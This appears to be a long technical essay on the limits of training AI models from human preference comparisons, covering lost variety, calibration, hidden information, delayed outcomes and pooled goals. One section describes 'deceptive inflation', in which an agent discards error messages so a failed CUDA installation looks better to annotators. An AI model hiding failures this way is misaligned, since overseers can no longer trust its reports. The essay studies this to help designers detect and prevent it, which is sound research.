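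That last figure makes the convergence look larger than it is, because answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found that between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang's team had reported 61% for all pairs under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas, so a real effect remains. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 43 models used a river in 90% of their answers, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity. Without a matched set of human answers, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Both teams studied finished models, so their results can't show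 how much of the similarity comes from preference training.

### A taste for the typical

Annotators may also push models towards conventional text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the more typical response, meaning the one to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability. The fitted weight on typicality was 0.57 using one model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

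They then worked out that if such a bias adds $\alpha$ times the log of a response's starting probability to the reward, training raises the starting probabilities of equally good responses to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Two equally good jokes that start at 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31% if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, the first joke's share is 99%. The HelpSteer weights don't fit directly into this formula, because the test used the average log-probability per word piece and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Typical text may also be clearer, which a correctness rating wouldn't measure.

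HelpSteer contains ratings of single responses, so this bias doesn't depend on the comparison format, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that more preference data doesn't remove it.

Optimisation can narrow a model's outputs even without annotators. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on grade-school maths problems, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers removed 37% of the original variety from the Instruct model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one way this can happen. Suppose valid answers earn 1, invalid answers earn 0, and the model can't represent the ideal policy, which would spread its probability over all the valid answers. A small $\beta$ then favours whichever policies the model can represent that produce the fewest invalid answers, and these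 tend to concentrate on a few safe answers.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Suppose a system answers 70% of one kind of question correctly but can't tell which answers are right. Annotators who know the answers compare the same response stated with 90% confidence and with 70% confidence. They prefer the confident version when the answer is right and the cautious one when it is wrong, so "90%" wins 70% of the comparisons. By the same reasoning, "99%" beats "90%", and training pushes the system towards claiming certainty. The comparisons don't record how much worse it is to be wrong at 99% confidence than at 70%.

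A proper scoring rule is a numerical score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier penalty, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the system above, which is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it claims certainty. The designer can therefore encourage calibration by scoring one answer at a time, without comparing sets of answers, as long as the correct answer is known and the score is a number. The designer also needs to reward correctness, since a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence incurs no penalty.

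Researchers often measure calibration using the probability a model assigns to its answer instead of the confidence it states in words. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that these probabilities are often well calibrated before preference training and may not be afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B using the same data. Supervised training on correct answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. For the classification tasks, each DPO pair consisted of the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one, and $\beta$ was 0.05.

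The arithmetic of the coin flip suggests why. Suppose a model can't tell a set of yes/no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Supervised training fits best when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If DPO starts from even odds and training runs to the end at $\beta = 0.05$, it multiplies the odds of "yes" by $(7/3)^{20}$, about 23 million. At $\beta = 1$ it would stop at 70%, but a model that started at 70% would still go on to 84%, because it would count the same evidence twice. So most of this overconfidence comes from the strength of optimisation, and a smaller part from adding evidence that the starting policy already contains.

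Developers can also repair calibration afterwards. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes a second round of tuning with two objectives, discouraging overconfidence and preserving the model's ability to tell the options apart.

### Showing annotators whole sets

The direct remedy for lost variety is to show annotators two sets of answers and ask which set is better. They can then prefer a set with one red and one blue answer to a set with two blue answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* adapts DPO to such data by replacing the score of a single answer with the average score of the set.

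Averaging has the same problem as the spelling example, because no scores for red and blue can rank the mixed set above both two blues and two reds. The method can still help. If the losing sets come from a model that outputs blue 80% of the time, most of them are all blue, so training makes red more likely. But the averaged scores don't stop red from rising past half, so the developer has to draw new sets and check. A reward model that takes all the answers in a set as input together doesn't have this limitation.

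*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps ordinary pairs but chooses them by comparing a set of responses. The developer samples a pool of responses to a prompt, scores each for quality and for how much it differs from the rest, and builds the pairs so that good but unusual responses win. This works better for stories and jokes, where more variety is usually welcome, than for goals that require some feature to appear at an exact rate.

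You can also ask the model for several answers at once, which turns the set into a single output that annotators can compare in the usual way. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues prompt for five responses with a probability for each, which requires no further training. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt and 3.01 with this one. Asking for a plain list of jokes already gave 2.93, so the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for all answers worked about as well or better. With GPT-4o and 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request achieved 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

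Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning before it answered. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for instance by asking for startling imagery, on 15 models and 12 topics. Among the answers they could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly. A line of ordinary code can make the random choice between red and blue.

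### Rewarding variety in the objective

Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts. One keeps the model close to its starting policy, and the other, with its own weight $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the typicality weight above), spreads probability over several answers. The solution becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

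With $\beta$ at 0.05 and an even start, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowers the share of blue from 98% to 88%, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 lowers the share to 55%. The 55% matches the annotators' split, not the designer's target. If a majority of annotators believe something false, the model will usually repeat it.

A large $\alpha$ also weakens the influence of the starting model. At $\alpha = 1$, a garbled sentence that was a million times less likely than a fluent one under the starting model is only about half as likely before the reward is applied. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines at high values of $\alpha$ and that a middle value worked best. When they asked for short stories about a doctor, the model trained with DPO kept giving her the same name. Setting $\alpha$ to twice $\beta$ made the stories more varied and produced far less garbled text than sampling more randomly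 from the DPO model.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The paper's method divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it, so the trained policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two equally rewarded colours would appear equally often, whatever their initial probabilities. But the method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which scores learned from comparisons lack. If blue scored 0.3 and the other colour 0.1, the policy would produce blue 75% of the time, but adding 100 to both scores would make the split almost even.

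### Measuring the rate and correcting it

If the target is a number, the designer can measure the rate and adjust the scores until the rate matches the target. In the coin-flip example, that means subtracting a little from blue's score whenever the model outputs blue too often. The correction settles at 0.20 if the model starts out choosing blue half the time, and at about 0.27 if it starts at 80%. The designer needs to measure the rate because, at $\beta = 0.05$, a correction that is off by 0.02 leaves a 60/40 split.

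Measuring refusals takes at least two rates, because a system that refuses everything would have a perfect rate on harmful prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measures refusals of harmless and harmful prompts separately. DPO reduced Qwen 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 92.4% to 89.5%. In two runs on a Llama model, one labelled harmless-first and the other harmful-first, refusals of harmless prompts ended at 29.5% and 74.8%. A designer who looked only at which responses won the comparisons would have missed these differences.

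A designer who requires 90% refusal on harmful prompts would accept Qwen 7B before DPO and reject it afterwards, if the test is large enough. With 400 harmful prompts, the standard error near 90% is 1.5 percentage points, too large to tell 89.5% from 90%. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 3,600 prompts.

To test equal treatment, the designer can send the same request many times, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the user's name, and compare the average replies. For salary advice, the average figures should agree within sampling error. A system could also pass by giving everyone the lower figure, so the designer still needs to judge separately whether the advice is good.

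## Whether anyone can make the comparison

Even when a score for each output can express the goal, someone has to be able to tell which of two outputs is better. The outputs may be too long to read, the result may come months later, or the annotator may not see the facts that matter. The two attempts may have started from very different situations, or both may be unacceptable. In each case the annotator can still pick one, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives that choice the same weight as any other.

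### Clips of a second or two

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning and made the annotator's job about as easy as possible. The researchers trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the usual reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. A reward model learned from these answers while the agent was still practising.

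With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots came close to robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari agents improved substantially on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. The researchers also taught behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves in less than an hour, so they knew what they were looking for.

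Annotators could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the data. The fitting step assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

The agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level of Q*bert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour and avoids enemies. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. A control experiment gives this some support. When a program answered the queries using the true score, the agent eventually did about as well as one trained on the score directly, so clips of that length could carry enough information. But the experiment with human feedback was run only once, and the researchers list other problems that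 may have affected human feedback across the games, such as labelling errors and contractors who judged inconsistently.

The researchers chose the clip length by timing the annotators. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers used the shortest clips in that range. A designer could time annotators in the same way on paragraphs of a report or steps of an agent's run.

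### Reward so far, or distance from the best

The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, so one agent might be about to lose while the other was well ahead. Annotators for the Atari games had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. The reward model also scores only what happens in the clip, by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps, a sum known as the partial return.

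People may not judge this way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that they judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from where it started. If chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on.

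Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charger, and two clips both begin five steps away. In the first, the robot takes two steps towards the charger, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so annotators who judge by partial return should split evenly. The first clip has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, and the second has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, gives the same figures for a similar pair. With negative regret as the score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of annotators will pick the first clip. The prediction stays the same if the first clip begins twenty steps away, so regret also allows a fair comparison between attempts with different starting points.

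Partial return and regret can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so partial return favours the first clip, while regret favours the second.

To find out which reading fits real choices, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 who showed that they understood it. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss, equivalent to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret described people better, but neither reading predicted their choices well, even though the researchers had excluded "can't tell" answers. Reward functions learned under either reading led to near-optimal driving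 when there were plenty of comparisons, but those learned under regret did so more often when there were few.

Partial return has a further problem in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal in these tasks. If each step earns 1 point instead of costing 1, annotators should make the same choices between clips, yet the best policy is now to stay away from the charger and keep collecting points. The constant does no harm when a policy chooses among whole responses to one prompt. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, but they did so to keep the endings from revealing the goal.

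Judging by regret avoids this problem, but annotators then need some idea of what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less safe to assume when annotators have less expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface, so a designer should tell annotators which judgement to make.

The two readings agree when both attempts are complete, start from the same point, and involve no luck, but when luck plays a part they can disagree again. Suppose one coding agent changes a live database without a backup and nothing goes wrong, while another makes a backup first and then loses its connection. An annotator who judges by results will pick the careless agent, but the designer probably wants the annotator to judge the decisions and pick the careful one.

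### When both attempts are bad

Early in training, most comparisons are between two failures. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. Such comparisons can still be useful. In the driving game Enduro, annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the game's score, as that agent rarely passed a car through random exploration.

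Comparing two failed attempts to pass a car can still be useful, because getting closer to the car is a step towards passing it. The same isn't true of two answers that both recommend dangerous doses of a medicine. The annotator may pick the more polite one, and training then makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Scores learned from these comparisons have no fixed zero, so they can't show that both answers were unacceptable.

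Drawing more responses has limited benefit. If 5% of a model's answers are acceptable, 90% of random pairs contain no acceptable answer, and even a batch of ten contains one only 40% of the time. A "both unacceptable" button lets the designer find the prompts where this happens. An expert can then write a good answer for those prompts, and annotators can compare it with the bad ones.

### When the decisive facts are hidden

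The standard rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for large motor forces. Viewers can't see forces in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the goal. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone building a real robot may care a lot about motor wear.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the effects of training when annotators see only part of what happened. In their model, the annotator forms a belief about the unseen part and picks whichever output has the higher expected value under that belief. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the annotator, which may not be the best one.

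In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The annotator sees only a log. The agent can run the CUDA installation with a setting that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the annotator thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried.

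A failure with the error in the log is worth −4 in total, and a hidden failure is worth −5. But the annotator values a log with no error at −2, the average of −5 and 1, so a hidden failure looks better than a logged one.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

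Training picks the second policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when annotators overestimate a policy more, on average, than they overestimate the truly best policy, and the policy also looks better to them. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

More suspicious annotators would fix this case, but only if they were over 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Suspicion can also lead training to a worse policy. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to stop after the driver. An annotator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values that policy at −4.4, although it is really worth 1. The annotator correctly values trying CUDA and logging the errors at −2.5, so training picks that instead. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, because the annotator suspects a hidden failure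 unless the log shows one. This is overjustification, in which training picks a policy that annotators underestimate less than the best policy but whose true value is lower.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever training in this setting selects a worse policy over a truly optimal one, the result is deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a log that depends only on what happened. The same problems arise with DPO.

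If a developer knew exactly what annotators believe when they see each log, the fitting step could correct for those beliefs, but no real developer has a complete list of them. In four simulated tests where ordinary training failed, this correction found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. It failed on the case in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the comparisons can't determine separate values for the two behaviors.

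It is simpler to show annotators the commands. When a hidden failure is compared with a logged one, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators who read only the log will pick the hidden failure 88% of the time, and that those who also see the commands will pick it 27% of the time. Showing the commands in only a few comparisons is not enough. If annotators' beliefs about silent logs stay the same, the commands have to be visible in about 62% of these comparisons before the logged failure wins a majority. Occasional checks are more useful as a separate test of whether the winners still win when annotators see everything, since discarding errors is only one way a model can learn to convince them.

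### When the result comes later

When an annotator judges advice, the outcome that would show whether it was good often hasn't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the assistant which products have it. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on feedback given at the end of the conversation, and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, in which the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement. In both cases, a language model played the customer and gave the feedback. In one example, the first version falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the second correctly said that none did.

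They then tested both versions on 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
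| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two versions of the assistant almost the same. A designer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the version that served customers much better.

Delayed feedback works here because the assistant's claims affect what the customer expects but not which features the product has. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world, since exaggerating to the customer doesn't change those outcomes. An inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice, though. Shopping was easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features. Simulating the results of career advice would mean predicting years of someone's life, and the researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and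 effect will need something more elaborate.

Their study also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so the second rating couldn't account for good purchases the assistant had talked them out of. Waiting for real outcomes avoids the errors of a simulation, but it is slow and brings back the problem of luck, since good advice sometimes turns out badly.

### When the outputs are too long to read

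Deep research systems search through many sources and write long reports, which take experts a long time to compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts, most of them computer scientists, to rank sets of three reports. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts were paid an average of $31 an hour. The 5,500 pairwise comparisons used for each Atari game took roughly five hours. Collecting as many for these reports would take about 1,450 hours and cost $45,000, counting each ranking as three comparisons.

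The experts agreed with each other only 55.0% of the time, though they could also declare ties, so the figure is hard to compare with those from forced choices. Agreement was higher in other studies, at 68.44% in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and 69.8% in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which avoided pairs with an obvious winner. In the largest of these datasets, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

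That last paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. Whether it is depends on why the experts disagreed. If 43% of the pairs have a winner that every expert can see and the experts choose at random on the rest, even a perfect judge would match their majority only 71% of the time. If instead every pair has a better report and each expert spots it 83% of the time, a perfect judge would match the majority 92% of the time, and paying for more experts per pair would make the labels more accurate.

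Three judgements per pair can't separate these explanations, because both predict unanimous verdicts on 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% in the data. Nine judgements per pair could, because all nine experts would agree on 43% of pairs if the rest are coin tosses, but on only 18% if every pair has a better report that is hard to spot. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* provides weak evidence that some of the disagreement is error. Its automated evaluator matched the majority of experts 73.5% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched each other, which wouldn't be expected if the disputed pairs were all coin tosses.

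High agreement doesn't mean the annotators are right, either. In the CUDA example, annotators who read only the log would agree with each other 79% of the time when comparing a hidden failure with a logged one, and most of them would be wrong. A designer can measure accuracy directly by changing a figure or citation in a good report so that it no longer supports the text, then checking whether annotators prefer the original. With 100 pairs, accuracy below about 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

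Averaging over many reports makes noisy comparisons more useful. Hwang and colleagues compared an automatic benchmark's scores with the experts' rankings. The correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. They conclude that pairwise preferences are best suited to ranking systems. This result is less encouraging for training, because the reward model has to score individual reports.

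### Shorter units and "can't tell"

Experts agreed much more when they judged single criteria than when they compared whole reports. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators decided whether a report satisfied, partially satisfied or failed to satisfy individual items on a rubric, a written list of criteria. Their agreement was 0.841 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the 5,651-pair dataset, where experts compared whole reports, the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.412. The reports and annotators were different, so the amount judged at once may not explain the whole gap.

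The easier judgements are also more numerous. *DRBench Pro* needed 3,695 of them for 12 reports, about 308 per report, and someone still has to decide how much each item counts. Judging items separately can also miss problems between parts of a report, as with the mixed spelling, unless one item covers whether the report contradicts itself. *CompareDR* (2026) uses an intermediate method, in which reviewers choose between two reports, or call a tie, on five separate dimensions and overall.

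In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 students and industry researchers compared the final reports of research agents and also voted on the individual steps that led to them. Voting on steps can reveal a bad step even when the final report is good, as long as the annotator can tell from the step itself that it was bad.

Some pairs will remain too hard to compare, and a "can't tell" button keeps guesses out of the data. But both Christiano's and Knox's teams dropped those answers, which can bias what remains. Suppose a coding model sometimes writes very dense code. In 40% of comparisons, annotators can follow it, see that it is good and pick it. In the rest, they click "can't tell". If the developer drops those pairs, dense code wins every remaining comparison that includes it, and training will make the model write more of it.

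The designer should therefore keep the "can't tell" answers and track how often they occur for each kind of output. If the rate rises during training, the policy is producing more outputs that annotators can't check. The designer should send a sample of the "can't tell" pairs to people with more time or better tools, who can also determine whether the annotators lacked information or the values themselves are incomparable.

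A fixed rule can settle some of the remaining comparisons. Christiano's team told annotators to prefer a pendulum they could see standing upright to one that had gone off the screen. This gives the agent a reason to stay in view, which has very little downside for a pendulum. In other tasks the downside may be large, as it was for the agent that attempted an installation that was bound to fail to show that it had nothing to hide.

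## Several goals in one choice

An annotator may have several goals but can choose only one response. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's lock, and annotators compare a response that complies with one that refuses. Some annotators are told to pick the more helpful response and always choose the one that complies, while others are told to pick the safer response and always choose the refusal. The developer then pools their choices without recording which instructions each annotator followed.

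If 80% of the labels favor helpfulness, compliance wins 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ above refusal. If 40% do, compliance scores 0.41 below refusal. The last column below assumes equal starting probabilities and a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$).

| Labels that reward helpfulness | Compliance's score minus refusal's | Compliance after training |
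|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1.39 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 20% | −1.39 | under 0.1% |

Each annotator judges the lock question the same way in every row, so the trade-off comes entirely from the mix of labels, which may depend only on how many annotators each team could hire. Asking a single annotator to pick the better response "overall" also merges the goals, because the choice doesn't show how heavily that person weighed safety.

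### How pooled labels add up

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the goal behind a label, the annotator's identity or the day of the week. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins at the best fit, so a response with more wins needs a higher score.

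Borda count follows the majority when there are two responses, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the pool also contains a second refusal, so that one is polite and the other curt. The helpfulness annotators, who provide 60% of the labels, rank compliance first, the polite refusal second and the curt one last. The safety annotators rank the polite refusal first, the curt one second and compliance last.

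| Response | Beats compliance | Beats polite refusal | Beats curt refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polite refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Compliance wins a majority against each refusal, but the fitted scores put the polite refusal 0.31 above compliance. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal starting probabilities, the trained model would refuse politely about 95% of the time. If the developer drops the curt refusal from the pool, compliance scores highest again. So the outcome depends on which other responses annotators saw, as well as on the mix of labels.

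Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, the helpfulness annotators could claim to prefer the curt refusal to the polite one. That would lower the polite refusal's average to 40% and raise the curt one's to 50%, leaving compliance in the lead.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about topics other than Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on this feedback therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

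Suppose 20% of students value the aid information at 1 and other content at 0, while 80% value the aid information at 0 and other content at 0.1. On average, students value the aid information at 0.20 and the other content at 0.08. But if every student clicks on their favourite, 80% of the clicks go to the other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that always returns the same scores for the same data can recover the ranking by average utility in every such case, however many comparisons it uses. The rankings do agree if the differences between annotators act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. That condition fails for the aid information because it is much more valuable to low-income students than to everyone else. They add that giving extreme preferences less weight can be good, since a system that catered to the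 people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Mixed labels in a real dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this effect in practice using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of its comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training.

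| Labels and scoring | Scores the harmful response higher | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. The researchers tested the reward models but didn't train chatbots with them. A chatbot trained to maximise such scores would be rewarded for giving the harmful responses the model preferred.

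The last two rows come from a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is wide when labels conflict over the response. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the distribution improved the results, because it penalises responses that do very badly under some of the labels. Ranking by the average score favoured the harmful response more often than the ordinary reward model did. A variant that assumes a bell-shaped distribution showed a similar pattern, with the rate falling from 30.5% using the average to 20.3% using the 1st percentile.

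The distributions can also reveal that a dataset mixes goals. In the bell-shaped variant, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two sets combined. A developer could run this check without knowing the goal behind any label. The cautious score is less precise because a bell-shaped distribution is symmetric. A response that a few people badly need can look as risky as one that a few people find harmful, and the college-aid information could end up even lower. Keeping the two sets apart is better if the developer knows the goal behind each label.

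### Goals that no weights can express

Once each goal has its own score, the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers this problem for systems that receive a reward at each step. Each policy has an expected total for each goal, and the designer ranks policies by applying a rule to those totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single per-step reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the totals.

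Strict priority is one rule that a fixed weighting can't reproduce. Suppose safety comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and helpfulness a weight of 1, a policy that is 0.001 points less safe but 2 points more helpful loses 1 point and gains 2, so it wins when it should lose. A larger weight only shrinks the safety gap at which this happens. Policies can differ by arbitrarily small probabilities, so any weight will still put some pair in the wrong order.

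A threshold causes a different problem, because no fixed set of weights can represent it. Suppose the designer cares only about safety until it reaches 5, and then wants the system to be as helpful as possible. Helpfulness would need a weight of zero until safety reached 5, when the weight on safety would have to drop to zero instead.

The worst-case rule ranks policies by the lower of their helpfulness and safety totals. It ranks a policy that scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, or (10,0), equal to one that scores (0,10). A weighted sum that reproduces this ranking must give both policies the same value, and so must give an even random mixture of them that value too. But the mixture averages (5,5), so the worst-case rule ranks it well above both.

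Now suppose the only policies available are (10,0), (4,5) and (0,10). The worst-case rule selects (4,5). With weights $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the sums are

$$10w, \qquad 5-w, \qquad 10(1-w).$$

The larger of the first and last is always above the middle one, so no non-negative weights select (4,5). (Weights of −1 on both goals would, but they reward the system for doing badly.) The even mixture scores (5,5), which is more helpful than (4,5) and just as safe, so the example matters only where mixing isn't allowed. Even where mixing is allowed, equal weights give the mixture the same sum as the two extreme policies. As with the coin flip between red and blue, the reward alone then doesn't push training towards the mixture.

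The mixture's average also doesn't show that half of its conversations score 0 on safety. If safety matters in every response, the designer can combine the scores before averaging. Suppose the three pairs are scores of single responses, and the reward is the lower number in each pair. The rewards are then 0, 4 and 0, so training favours (4,5), and the mixture averages 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers rules based on each goal's overall total. Before choosing weights, a designer therefore needs to decide whether each goal concerns the average or every response.

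Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the best one first. If a designer only needs one policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some per-step reward can achieve this. They require the full order because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

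### When users disagree

Pooling the choices of many users raises the same problem as pooling several goals. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility this pooling can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best policy would give users twice the average utility of the trained one.

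In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number $s$ sets how strongly differences in utility affect users' choices. (They call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) At $s = 5$, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time, but picks one with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 only 62% of the time.

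Put the college students into this model. The 20% who need the aid information nearly always pick it, and 38% of the others pick it by chance. In total it wins 50% of the time, so the clicks look like coin tosses even though the aid information is worth 2.5 times as much on average. Suppose there are many other responses that the majority likes equally well. They split evenly against each other too, and if each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data shows which response is the valuable one. More users wouldn't help. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

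$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses.

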